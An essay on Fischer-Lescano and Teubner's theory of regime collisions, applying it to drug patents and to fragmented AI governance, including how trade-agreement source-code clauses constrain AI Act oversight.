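# Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's theory of regime collisions and fragmented AI governance

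## Why global law splits into colliding regimes, and what the authors propose

The theory of regime collisions draws on legal sociology to explain why law beyond the nation state has no single order and why its parts keep conflicting. Two German legal scholars, Andreas Fischer-Lescano and Gunther Teubner, set it out in 2004. They argue that global law splits by social function, such as trade, health and security, because world society has split that way, and that no higher law can reunite it. In their view, lawyers can at most get the separate bodies of law to take account of one another. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now come from trade agreements, human-rights treaties, security controls and technical standards. That makes AI an obvious case for the theory, although few writers on AI governance use it directly (Teubner himself made proposals for AI in 2025).

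Teubner, a professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, had written since the 1980s about legal orders that develop without a state. Fischer-Lescano came from the theory of transnational human rights. Teubner presented their article, *Regime-Collisions*, at a symposium of the Michigan Journal of International Law, on a panel about the role of the state. The two authors break with the idea that international law rests on the will of states and look to many other rule-makers, most of them private. For that reason, the commentator whose reply the journal printed as *The Legitimacy of International Law and the Role of the State* could not imagine better devil's advocates. A short German book, *Regime-Kollisionen*, followed in 2006, with case studies on copyright, medicine patents, construction, finance, criminal law and cybercrime.

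### Luhmann's hypothesis

The article opens with Niklas Luhmann's 1971 "speculative hypothesis" that global law would fragment radically, along the lines of social sectors rather than territories. Luhmann, the German sociologist whose systems theory both authors use, based this hypothesis on a distinction between two kinds of expectation.

A normative expectation is one that people keep even when it is not met. Someone whose bicycle is stolen still expects people not to steal. A cognitive expectation is one that people revise when it turns out to be wrong, as a chemist does when a reaction fails. Politics, morality and law rest mostly on normative expectations, while the economy, science and technology rest mostly on cognitive ones. Luhmann thought that the move from national societies to a single world society would make the economy, science and technology more important relative to politics,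 morality and law.

In *Fragmented Foundations*, a later chapter that restates the argument, Teubner gives most of the explanation for why law divided. For centuries, nation states had divided law by territory. Markets, science, technology, medicine and sport then outgrew national borders, while politics and law went global more slowly. There was no world state to set the boundaries of the new legal orders, so those orders divided by subject matter.

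If the economy, science and technology lead world society, then it has something like a centre, which is hard to reconcile with radical fragmentation. Marcelo Neves raised this question when he reviewed the book in Forschung Frankfurt's *Recht in den Spannungsfeldern der Weltgesellschaft* (2007). He left it open, noting that Luhmann himself later moved away from the idea of such a primacy. The rest of the argument does not depend on this primacy, since it requires only that several spheres operate worldwide, each by its own logic.

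### From function systems to regimes

Luhmann calls such a sphere a function system. Each one sorts whatever it deals with by a two-way distinction, called its code. The economy's code is paying or not paying, law's is legal or illegal, and science's is true or untrue. Function systems consist of communications, such as payments, judgments and published findings, and people are outside them. A doctor who writes a prescription, bills for it and worries about a malpractice suit takes part in medicine, the economy and law, but the three systems remain separate. Codes also leave things out. For example, a price reflects demand and ability to pay, but not whether someone who cannot pay will die.

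Law has to deal with all these spheres. *Contested collisions*, the introduction by Blome, Fischer-Lescano and colleagues to a 2016 volume on the theory, describes how the legal system applies its own code to another system's affairs and forms a regime around that system. A regime is a body of rules centred on one issue or sphere, with its own procedures and its own responses to violations. The International Law Commission's study group on fragmentation used a similar definition. Every regime still distinguishes legal from illegal, but the sphere it serves shapes what counts as legal.

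The World Trade Organization (WTO) is Teubner's leading example. Its law is defined by issue rather than territory and applies alongside national law, so a drug sold in Johannesburg falls under both South African law and world trade law.

States did not make all of the regimes. Teubner writes of a "norm hunger" among people who do business, research, broadcasting or medicine worldwide. They need more rules than governments and treaties provide, so they make their own. His best-known examples are *lex mercatoria*, the law of international commerce, and *lex digitalis*, its counterpart for the internet. Multinational companies add internal legal orders. Counting such rules as law means giving up the assumption that law must come from a state or a treaty, which many lawyers will not want to do. Whether they count matters because a hierarchy of norms is already hard to imagine among treaties,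 and Blome and colleagues think private regimes remove any remaining hope of one.

A regime becomes self-standing once it has rules about who may make its rules, how to recognise them and what happens when they are broken. Some regimes also acquire something like a constitution, with governing bodies, defined powers and basic rights. Teubner expects this to sharpen conflicts between regimes, since a regime with its own constitution depends less on the others.

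### Patents on medicines

Fischer-Lescano and Teubner examine several disputes, including one over patents on medicines, which Teubner's *The Anonymous Matrix* (2005) revisits through a South African case. Hazel Tau and other complainants accused GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim of charging excessive prices for antiretroviral drugs against HIV, and said these prices directly caused avoidable deaths. In October 2003 South Africa's Competition Commission largely agreed, while allowing the firms to recover development costs. To use competition law, the complainants had to present a claim about people dying as a claim about what consumers paid.

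The prices depended on patents backed by an international regime. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires member states to make patents available for pharmaceutical products, and other members can enforce that duty through the WTO's dispute procedure. A lawyer who works in this regime sees a patent as the reward that pays for research, and a cheap copy as an infringement unless an exception covers it. A lawyer who starts from the right to health, which the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects, asks who is going without treatment and why, and expects the patent to be justified.

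Neither lawyer finds a reason within the regime to stop and give way. Much of the theory depends on the claim that each regime tends to extend its own logic at the expense of the others. Teubner models this on political power. Once politics had separated from religion and custom, nothing within it limited how far power could reach, and the limits came from outside, when people fought for fundamental rights. He sees the same pattern in knowledge, technology and money, where the distinction between paying and not paying sets no limit on how many things are given a price.

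Teubner reads even Josef Mengele's experiments on prisoners as partly a product of science's tendency to take every opportunity for new knowledge unless something outside science restrains it. Readers may well object to this, although he adds, in a note on crimes by organisations, that collective responsibility does not remove individual responsibility. He supports the general claim with historical illustration and social theory. He does not measure the tendency, and a regime that restrained itself would count against his claim.

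On a strict reading, the Covenant and TRIPS do not contradict each other. The Covenant does not order states to do anything that TRIPS forbids, and a state can in principle comply with both. Yet the dispute persists. The concept of a regime collision is meant to describe this kind of dispute, in which a clash between regimes expresses a conflict between the social logics behind them. In a passage from the 2004 article that Blome and colleagues quote, Fischer-Lescano and Teubner trace fragmentation to "contradictions between society-wide institutionalized rationalities, which law cannot solve".

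Many of the same states signed both treaties, but they may still struggle to resolve the conflict between them. Drawing on the international lawyers Bruno Simma and Dirk Pulkowski, Blome and colleagues explain that these states negotiated the treaties at different times, through different departments and in different bargains. A trade ministry and a health ministry can want incompatible things while serving the same government. The same problem arises outside medicines. A lawyer can treat shrimp fishing as a matter of free trade, of managing fish stocks or of saving endangered species, and that starting point can decide the outcome.

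### Three theses, and no court above the regimes

Fischer-Lescano and Teubner, in *Collisions de régimes*, the 2013 French version of the article, condense the argument into three theses:

- Legal fragmentation reflects a deeper fragmentation of global society, in several dimensions at once. An explanation from law, politics, economics or culture alone will miss it.
- Normative unity is therefore unattainable from the outset, because there is no level above the fragments at which anyone could resolve their conflicts.
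- Only a weak compatibility between the fragments is possible, and it depends on a conflicts law that works by the logic of a network.

The medicines dispute illustrates this missing level. A WTO panel rules on WTO agreements, and the UN committee that monitors the Covenant rules on the Covenant. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, but it takes no appeals from either body. The institutions also disagree about which law ranks higher. A UN human-rights sub-commission argued that human rights have primacy over patents, while the WTO holds that the two complement each other.

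Blome and colleagues allow one exception to the lack of hierarchy. A few norms, known as *ius cogens*, bind all states and override any treaty, such as the prohibition of genocide. Neither patent protection nor access to medicines has that status, so the exception does not settle the conflict between them.

They also record a historical objection by the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who says that international law never had a golden age of unity. In his view, it was always fragmented and has only recently begun to grow together in some respects. This weakens the claim that the law is becoming more fragmented, but it doesn't affect the claim that the law lacks a hierarchy.

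### Conflicts law between regimes

Fischer-Lescano and Teubner take their remedy from conflicts law, an old branch of law that governs how legal orders treat each other's norms. Lawyers developed it for cases that touch several countries. When a German buyer sues an Indian seller over goods that spoiled in Dubai, the judge asks which country's law fits the case and how far to respect the others, without ranking one above another. States have long managed this way without a world legislator.

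Lawyers can also resolve a clash between rules by holding that a later rule displaces an earlier one, or that a special rule displaces a general one. Those maxims work best when both rules belong to one system. Michaels and Pauwelyn, in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?*, treat these maxims and conflicts law as different techniques for a fragmented international law. Conflicts law is the natural choice for anyone who accepts that regimes form no single system. *From conflicts law to transformative law facing fragmented globalisation*, a recent article in European Law Open, predicts that conflicts law will return as the main toolbox for Europe's dealings with the rest of the world. That is closer to its traditional use, between territories, than to the one Fischer-Lescano and Teubner have in mind.

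Conflict-of-laws rules are harder to apply between regimes than between countries. A judge can often tie a contract to a place, but a patent on an HIV drug belongs wholly to both trade and health, so no similar link can assign it to one of them. The body hearing the case therefore has to decide it from within its own regime and bring the other regime's norms into the decision, because it cannot pass the case to a single right legal order.

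The German book describes this with a phrase that means roughly that the deciders remain entangled in a perspective. Kiesow (2007) quotes the phrase in *CIPRDP/EVÜ/DSU/TRIPS/ICSID/WIPO/EAPC*, a review of the book, along with the procedural demands that follow it. Deciders should hear other interests, neutralise differences in power, balance interests fairly and keep the common good in view. Kiesow admires the analysis but doubts that ethics committees are a good example of such a procedure.

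### Mutual observation

The second part of the remedy is for regimes to form a network, in which the people who run each regime watch what the others do from one dispute to the next and respond in their own regime's terms. Teubner calls the effect irritation, Luhmann's word for an outside disturbance that a system processes by its own logic. For example, a human-rights ruling does not bind a WTO panel, but it can disturb the panel's routine if the panel's members know of the ruling and feel they must explain why they decide otherwise.

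That sounds thin, and others have tried to give it legal form. Lars Viellechner, whose proposal Blome and colleagues summarise, wants each side to defer to the other's decisions by default and take the other's solutions into account as far as possible. He finds such networks already operating among national constitutional courts, regional human-rights courts and the courts of the European Union. The precedent is encouraging, but it is an easy case because those courts share a vocabulary of rights that trade panels and health agencies lack.

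Some treaties specify how legal regimes should deal with each other. Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, lets the UN Security Council request a renewable deferral of an investigation in the interest of peace. The Court can still treat the matter as a crime and the Council can still treat it as a threat to security, but the rule settles how one responds to the other. Blome and colleagues caution that such a rule helps only if people accept both the rule and the solutions it prescribes as legitimate.

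Law can also play a smaller role, securing only the conditions under which another sphere regulates itself. Isabell Hensel and Teubner propose registering medical trials on these grounds, which would protect the integrity of science from economic pressure, along with patients' rights.

### Re-entry, and what would change for medicines

All of this has little effect unless something changes inside the regime that decides. Fischer-Lescano and Teubner call this change re-entry, in which one regime reconstructs another's concerns in its own terms so that it can take them into account. The word comes from the mathematician George Spencer-Brown and refers to a distinction that reappears within one of its own two sides. In the medicines case, the distinction is between patent law and health. After re-entry, patent law itself distinguishes between patents that health considerations limit and patents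 that they do not.

Teubner mainly wants to write general limits that protect health into the law of the WTO, the UN and the World Intellectual Property Organization. He does not want price controls on particular companies. He also thinks it inadequate to weigh a patient's right to life against a company's right to property, because the problem is the rules under which all the companies operate. Suits like Hazel Tau's are still useful, since a court can only hear a claimant against a defendant, and the larger conflict has to reach it in that form.

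Teubner lists stronger measures to use if access to medicines still does not improve lastingly. One is a simple, cheap and transparent right to compulsory licensing, under which a government lets others make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Another is a system of licences or exceptions graded by a country's economic capacity. The most radical would temporarily remove certain medicines from international patent protection.

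Suppose a WTO panel hears a complaint against a country that has licensed copies of an HIV drug (the example is not Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's). Under conflicts law, the panel would treat the right to health as the norm of another legal order that deserves respect, without first proving that it outranks TRIPS. Under mutual observation, the panel would look at how health and human-rights bodies had judged similar measures. Re-entry would give it a rule of patent law to apply, perhaps a graded exception that covers the country. The panel would stay within its own regime but treat health as more than an outside objection.

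WTO members had already moved slightly in this direction in 2001 with the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health, which took some steps towards better access but left the agreement's basic structure alone. Calling the declaration re-entry is an application of the theory, but the fit is close, including the modest result. The example also shows a drawback of the remedy. Teubner accepts that the solution must always come from the viewpoint of one of the conflicting regimes. Here that regime is the WTO, which therefore decides how far to take health concerns into account.

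Fischer-Lescano and Teubner expect little of law. In a passage from their book, quoted by Neves in Forschung Frankfurt, they write that law can at most limit damage, by compensating for the harm that the spheres do to one another and containing the harm to people and nature. Teubner is even more pessimistic about human rights. He considers it strictly impossible for law to do justice to actual human beings, and leaves it the task of removing unjust situations. Conflicts that start in society need not be resolved by law, however, and Fischer-Lescano and Teubner also consider giving some decisions back to politics. In the medicines dispute, this would presumably mean governments reopening TRIPS.

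## Objections, and the rival account used for AI

The earliest objections appeared in the same journal issue as the article. Andreas Paulus (2004), in *Commentary to Andreas Fischer-Lescano & Gunther Teubner*, grants that law increasingly divides by issue. In many international bodies, he writes, it may matter more whether a delegate thinks as a trade lawyer or a human-rights lawyer than whether she represents the United Kingdom or Morocco. But he objects that Fischer-Lescano and Teubner leave too little to the state.

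### Who speaks for outsiders

Paulus sees states as the main place where people can debate and decide democratically, with no substitute. A sector that makes its own rules also affects people who had no say in them. He uses the Yahoo! case, in which a French court ordered the company to block a racist page in France because displaying it there broke French criminal law. The alternative was to leave such questions to the internet's own bodies, such as ICANN, which manages domain names. Paulus imagines an eighty-year-old Holocaust survivor who never goes online and reads about neo-Nazi sites in her local paper. The sites hurt her, but she has no part in an internet community that regulates itself.

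Some conflicts also leave no room for compromise. If people could catch tuna only by killing dolphins, someone would have to choose, and Paulus thinks the choice needs a process that the international community at large accepts. He also points out that in almost all of Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's own cases, from Yahoo! to patents, the rules came from states or from bodies that states had set up.

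Teubner's best answer to Paulus came two decades later in *Expanding Europe's conflicts-law constitution*, where he argues with Christian Joerges. Joerges treats European law as a conflicts law between member states and wants democratic politics to supervise private rule-making. But he also supplies part of a reply to Paulus by pointing out that states, too, make decisions that affect people abroad who have no vote on them. Teubner adds that most of the world's states lack democratic legitimacy, and asks why private regimes should meet a higher standard than those states before their rules count as law. He also points out that outsiders already put pressure on institutions through protest groups, NGOs, lawsuits and press reports.

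This answers the claim that only states can include outsiders. It helps the woman in Paulus's example less, because she would need some organisation to take up her cause. Teubner partly concedes this when he writes that negotiation cannot justify rules if one side is much stronger or third parties bear the harm. In those cases he wants constitutional rights to bind private bodies directly. But someone has to enforce such rights, as a French court did in the Yahoo! case. Paulus is right that the theory still needs states, even if they are no longer the only source of law.

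Paulus also argues that the theory assumes some of the unity it denies. Fischer-Lescano and Teubner expect every regime to respect human rights and to let people participate, and he calls such shared commitments "value-glue". Yet he allows that when one regime borrows a norm from another, the norm can count either as the borrowing regime's own choice or as evidence of a common system. He does not want a strict hierarchy either. *Between Constitutionalization and Fragmentation* (Paulus 2011) argues for a pluralist understanding of constitutionalism. This disagreement is smaller than the one over legitimacy. Regimes can share a commitment to human rights and still disagree about what it requires of a drug patent.

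### The lawyers' toolbox

In 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, finished four years of work on fragmentation. In *Fragmentation of International Law*, its chairman, Martti Koskenniemi (2006), accepts much of Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's sociology. He cites their article, thanks them for their help, and describes the new regimes as part of a growing specialisation of society. He also recalls that in 1953 the lawyer Wilfred Jenks foresaw the need for something like conflicts law between treaty regimes. But he concludes that fragmentation poses no very serious danger to legal practice, because lawyers already know how to relate one rule to another.

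The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides the framework for resolving conflicts between rules. Besides applying the maxims that favor later and more specific rules, lawyers ask whether one rule ranks higher and how the surrounding law bears on both. For Koskenniemi, two rules conflict if they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem, even when a state could obey both, so the dispute over HIV drugs would count as a conflict.

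The group also agreed a shorter set of forty-two conclusions, the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006). These include a principle of harmonisation, under which lawyers should try to read several norms that bear on one issue as a single set of compatible obligations. According to the United Nations, the Commission "took note" of the conclusions, which is weaker than adopting them.

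These techniques work best when one body has the authority to apply them to both rules, and the Commission deliberately did not address which body that should be. The question matters in Koskenniemi's example, a dispute over the MOX plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in England. The dispute went before a tribunal under the law of the sea, another under a treaty on the North-East Atlantic, and the European Court of Justice. The judges in the law-of-the-sea proceedings held that even identical rights in these treaties have "a separate existence", and that different institutions might apply the same rule differently. Koskenniemi offers techniques for such a case but no ready-made solution.

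The Vienna Convention also covers only treaties, while much of the theory is about private regimes. In April 2006 Koskenniemi wrote that the law of treaties unites "most of the new regimes", and by July the group's conclusions had changed this to "practically all". Neither claim applies to *lex mercatoria* or the rules that internet bodies make for themselves.

Courts have nevertheless done more with the toolbox than Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's low expectations of law suggest. In *The refinement of international law*, Anne Peters (2017) thinks it is time to "bury the f-word" (fragmentation) and study how judges coordinate regimes. One of her examples is *Urbaser v. Argentina*, in which a Spanish consortium brought an investment claim after the province of Buenos Aires ended its water concession. Argentina filed a human rights counterclaim, the first that an investment tribunal of this kind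 examined on its merits.

In the theory's terms, which Peters does not apply here, this looks like a step towards re-entry, because arbitrators who normally protect investors had to consider a human-rights argument within investment law. Peters also says that institutions favour their own regime's values because the people who run them know its law best. That explains some of the same behaviour with far less sociological theory.

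### Regimes that get along, and regimes that dominate

Jeffrey Dunoff and Sebastian Oberthür, whose chapters Blome and colleagues summarise, argue that most regimes interact without much trouble. They think scholars who concentrate on collisions mistake pathological cases for typical ones.

One reply is that a lack of disputes does not prove that regimes are compatible. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe a "chilling" effect in which fear of colliding with WTO rules has led negotiators to keep trade measures out of environmental treaties. Trade law in effect prevailed before a dispute could start, so counting disputes would miss the conflict.

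Another of their examples supports the theory less well. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting substances, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. One environmental regime worked against another, and states eventually amended the Protocol to deal with the conflict. It is hard to find two social logics behind this conflict, so by the theory's definition it was probably not a regime collision. If many conflicts are like this one, the theory explains less.

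Kolja Möller makes almost the opposite complaint. According to Blome and colleagues, he thinks that if regimes merely adjust to each other, nobody can ask whether a dominant regime should exist at all. From this more radical position, managing collisions looks like "creeping managerialism". Möller turns instead to people who might challenge a regime's logic from below. Stefan Oeter is more hopeful in the same volume, because he thinks collisions can mobilise the public and open a debate about fundamental norms.

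In his 2025 article, Teubner moves partly towards Möller's position. He quotes the legal theorist Emilios Christodoulidis, who says that the imbalance between function systems is built into global capitalism, and he accuses the economy and politics of colonising weaker spheres such as science and art. One of his examples is open access, which began as an attempt to free research from the big academic publishers. The publishers then started charging authors instead of readers and profited from the change, which threatens to exclude scholars in the Global South in particular. Teubner wants EU law to support journals that charge neither readers nor authors, partly by redirecting funding, and he suggests antitrust measures against the big publishers.

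Such measures could hurt a dominant industry but would leave it in place. The same is true of most of what Fischer-Lescano and Teubner propose on medicines. Their remedies limit how far a regime can expand, so they offer little to anyone who wants to abolish it.

### The regime complex

Researchers who study overlapping institutions in AI governance have mostly used a different concept, the regime complex, which comes from international relations. Cihon and colleagues define it as a network of three or more international regimes on a common issue, whose memberships overlap and whose interactions may cause problems. Kal Raustiala and David Victor applied the concept to plant genetic resources in 2004, the same year as Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's article.

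Scholars of regime complexes start from an idea of a regime similar to Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's, but they ask which institutions overlap, who belongs to them, and whether the overlap makes the institutions more or less effective. They trace conflicts to diverging goals or rules. Fischer-Lescano and Teubner trace them further, to the social logic that each regime serves.

Cihon and colleagues describe part of the history of drug patents as forum shopping, in which governments choose the institution that suits them. Developed states resisted efforts to deal with intellectual property at the UN Conference on Trade and Development. They pushed the issue towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later the WTO, over the protests of developing states.

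This account identifies who acted and what they gained. Fischer-Lescano and Teubner's theory would describe the same move as the economy extending its logic into medicine (again an application of the theory), which explains little about the bargaining. The theory better explains why the conflict continued after the bargain, since patent lawyers and health lawyers still saw different problems.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, whose work Peters discusses, go further and argue that powerful states fragment international law on purpose. These states avoid broad agreements, negotiate one-time deals with no way to update them, and avoid creating strong courts or agencies. If a regime becomes too responsive to weaker states, the powerful ones start another. Peters is not sure that the examples prove a deliberate pattern. If the pattern is deliberate, self-interest explains some fragmentation without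 reference to function systems.

### What AI researchers have done with it

Cihon and colleagues wrote when global AI governance was just beginning. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States had blocked it at the G7, and negotiations had moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. UN agencies for labour, telecommunications, shipping and aviation were starting work on AI, while diplomats discussed autonomous weapons under a separate convention. Cihon and colleagues asked whether a single central institution would do better, and looked to the history of trade, environmental and other regimes for an answer.

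| Consideration | Which way it points | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Centralise | The WTO has influenced even environmental treaties |
| Cost and participation | Centralise | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain states with few resources |
| Speed and adaptability | Decentralise | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 |
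| Wide membership or strict rules | Decentralise | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either way | Campaigners against landmines won a ban by moving to a new forum, but powerful states usually gain most |
| Policy coordination | Either way | Separate trade treaties grew together into the WTO, but only over decades |

They concluded that a well-designed central body could help but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether the existing institutions contradict each other and whether they coordinate and fill gaps. They also doubted their own question a little, because if the real problem is geopolitical, a central institution may just complicate the power struggle.

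Matthijs Maas, one of the three, later made regime complexity a main part of his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Simon Chesterman's review of it, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), describes how patchy AI governance remains. In 2024 the UN estimated that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. A new UN scientific panel on AI first met in July 2026, but most global commitments on AI are still non-binding.

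Maas sees some advantages in fragmented governance, since several institutions can experiment and learn from each other. Chesterman finds that optimistic. He mainly objects that Maas says what "we" should do about AI (more than 400 times, by Chesterman's count) without explaining why those who hold power would do it. A few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to bringing their digital laws into line with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

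Chesterman is writing about Maas, but the objection also applies to Fischer-Lescano and Teubner. Their theory has always included powerful private rule-makers. It explains less about why so few firms hold this power, or what would make them share it, because it is about the logic of the economy rather than the interests of particular companies.

### Territory or function

AI also raises a harder problem for the theory. Luhmann predicted that law would divide by sector rather than territory, but much of what people call fragmentation in AI governance is territorial. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and China has its own binding rules, while in mid-2026 the US government was relying on voluntary scrutiny of advanced models before release. Chesterman notes that most hard regulation of AI has come from states, with the EU's act as the leading example. In a negotiation over AI, it clearly matters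 whether Paulus's delegate represents the EU, the US or China.

Part of the reason may be that governments can regulate AI more easily than the theory suggests. According to Chesterman, Maas finds that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. The computing power and companies behind the most advanced models are also concentrated in a few countries.

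Defenders of the theory could answer that politics and law globalise more slowly than technology, as Teubner's earlier work says, so territorial rules for AI might be an early stage. That is possible, but it postpones any test of the theory indefinitely unless someone says how long the stage should last.

A better reply is that law can divide by function and by territory at once. Peters notes that trade, investment and human-rights law each have universal and regional agreements. Teubner develops a similar idea for Europe, which he calls "double diversity". He argues that Europe has for centuries had many nation states and many function systems, which cut across each other but are closely interwoven. Different countries led in different spheres, such as Italy in Renaissance art, France in state power under Louis XIV and Britain in the capitalist economy. He concludes that Europe's conflicts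 law must deal with clashes between function systems as well as clashes between states.

Teubner wrote this to extend Joerges's work, not to answer the territorial objection, but it fits some of the facts about AI. A Brussels official working on AI rules has to think about Washington and Beijing, and also about colleagues responsible for trade, security and fundamental rights. Teubner also remarks that China and Russia tend to accumulate power and the United States tends to accumulate money. If so, AI rules might differ between territories partly because a different function system dominates in each.

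However, Teubner claims double diversity for Europe alone. Many regions have many nations, he says, but only Europe combined them with function systems in this way. Applying the idea to the whole world means dropping that claim, and a passing remark about power and money is little evidence for doing so.

The reply also weakens the original prediction. Events could disprove the claim that law would divide by sector rather than territory, but almost any set of AI rules would fit the claim that it divides by both. The remaining, more modest prediction is that the same conflicts between social logics will recur within and across the territorial blocs.

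That expectation is still worth testing, and Paulus's remark about the delegate suggests how. If the theory is right, trade officials in Brussels and Washington should hold similar views of a disputed AI rule and disagree with the human-rights officials in their own governments. If officials mostly side with their own government whatever their field, functional division explains little about AI governance.

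## Trade rules against AI oversight and security controls

There is some evidence of such a split inside the European Commission during the drafting of the AI Act. According to a news report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, the Commission's trade department sent several requests about the draft to its digital-policy department. A digital trade agreement then led the drafters to restrict who could see the source code of AI systems, the text programmers write that is translated into instructions a computer can run. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained the internal documents through a freedom of information request.

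### Clauses that protect source code

Since 2018 several trade agreements have barred governments from demanding the source code of foreign software. The usual reason is to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company hand over valuable knowledge before it can sell in the country. Léa Auffret writes in *Civil society proposals to reconcile trade rules* (2023) that companies complained of such demands, especially in China and Russia, and that the demands often led to theft of intellectual property. Because a company can't take a secret back once a competitor has it, the software industry group BSA wants governments to give up demanding code as a condition of market access, though it allows for regulatory needs in some cases.

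The source code clauses in trade agreements differ a good deal. Kristina Irion's *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) reprints those in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The EU's clause with Britain is Article 207, in the *Digital Trade* title of the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement. Its newer clause with Singapore is Article 11 of the *Agreement on Digital Trade* (Council of the European Union, 2025).

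| Agreement | What the ban protects | When an authority may still demand code |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | No specific exception for regulators, though they may require changes to code, and patent rules still apply |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and any algorithm expressed in it | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
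| EU-UK, Article 207 | Source code in general, whether or not the demand is a condition of market access | If a court, tribunal or competition authority asks, or a regulator protecting the public safety of users online |
| EU-Singapore, Article 11 | Source code, when the demand is a condition of trade or use | If regulators, police, courts or conformity assessment bodies need it to enforce laws with a legitimate public aim, before or after sale |

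Trade agreements usually also have security exceptions and general exceptions for aims such as public order. Irion calls these a second line of defence. A government that relies on a general exception must prove that its measure meets a demanding legal test, while a security exception is easier to invoke.

### A request for a hiring tool's code

Article 74 of the AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, inspect the code of high-risk AI systems under two conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an online edition of the text as of July 2026, access to the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the authority must have exhausted, or found insufficient, testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents. The authority must also give reasons and keep what it learns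 confidential. It can get the documentation and training data more easily, using remote technical interfaces where appropriate.

Suppose that in 2028, once the Act's duties for such systems apply, a German employer screens job applicants with software from a company in Leeds. Women complain that the tool scores them too low. The German authority studies the documents and the data, runs tests, and finds a gap that it cannot explain. It then asks for the source code, and the company refuses. (The example is invented, but the consumer organisation BEUC (2025) worries about a similar one, in which authorities struggle to check whether a system from Singapore discriminates in hiring or credit scoring.)

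A trade lawyer would start with Article 207, because a public authority is requiring access to a British company's code, and the article forbids this unless an exception applies. Whether the tool is unfair to women would come up only later, when the EU has to justify the request. A discrimination lawyer would start with a woman who did not get an interview. That lawyer would treat the code as evidence, and the company's wish for secrecy as a reason to handle it carefully but not to withhold it.

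The specific exceptions fit this case badly. The authority is neither a court nor a competition authority, and it would be a stretch to call unfair hiring a matter of "public safety with regard to users online". A court order for the code would fall under the exception for courts. Without one, the EU would probably have to use the general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to maintain public order or to enforce laws that are themselves compatible with the agreement. Article 74 would help the EU show necessity, because trade lawyers ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked, and the German authority would already have tried the obvious ones. The EU would have a good case but could still lose.

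No single court or tribunal has authority over the whole dispute. The company could challenge the request in a German court, which would apply EU law. It could not rely on the trade agreement there because the agreement gives private parties no right to do so. Only the British government could bring a claim under Article 207, and an arbitration tribunal set up under the agreement would decide it. The tribunal could find a breach but could not strike down Article 74.

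The two conditions in Article 74 may exist partly because of trade law. According to Auffret, the drafters first wanted authorities and independent auditors to have broad access to code, and narrowed that access to comply with the EU-UK agreement. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* confirms that the trade department gave input on the Act, although another department was in charge. The Commission at first withheld some documents because publishing them could have weakened its position in trade talks. Trade was not necessarily the only reason for the change, since EU law already protects trade secrets and legislators might have made access to source code a last resort anyway.

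If Auffret is right, this is close to re-entry, though she does not apply the concept here herself. It runs in the opposite direction from the medicines case, where health was supposed to limit trade law from within. The people writing AI oversight rules built a trade concern into them before anyone had brought a dispute, which resembles the chilling effect that Cihon and colleagues describe in environmental treaties.

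### How much the clauses limit accountability

Irion's main objection is that the specific exceptions suit investigations of individual cases, after something has gone wrong. A law requiring independent audits of all high-risk systems, or certification before sale, would conflict with the typical clause and depend on the general exceptions. Countries do not yet agree on standards for governing algorithms, which makes it harder to prove that a particular audit is necessary. The specific exceptions also cover only public bodies, so a legislator could not safely give journalists or academics the same access. Irion points out that academics have done this work well. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, American researchers found the section of code responsible for the cheating.

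She also argues that the clauses protect more than they need to. Copyright and trade-secret law already cover software under TRIPS. The EU, Japan, the UK and the United States do not force the kind of technology transfer the clauses are meant to prevent. They include the clauses in agreements with one another mainly to set a model for later negotiations with other countries.

The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that the USMCA allows access to code for a specific investigation, but a regulator may need to see the code before it has grounds to open one. This is a good objection to a law that relies on code inspection alone, but it is weaker against Article 74, because an authority can first find signs of discrimination in test results and data.

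Irion's argument about application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, is less convincing. She says that programmers write these interfaces in source code too, so the ban covers them and may prevent laws that require access for outside testers. But a tester can send a thousand job applications through an interface and compare the scores without reading the code behind it, so a tribunal could well decide that access to the interface is not access to its source code.

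It is also unclear how much source code would reveal about a modern AI system, because much of a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The clauses in the table do not mention weights. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Luca Bertuzzi, March 2026) reports on draft rules that would let the Commission inspect both the code and the weights of general-purpose models. None of the EU agreements discussed here covers software owned by companies in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

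### From collision to exception

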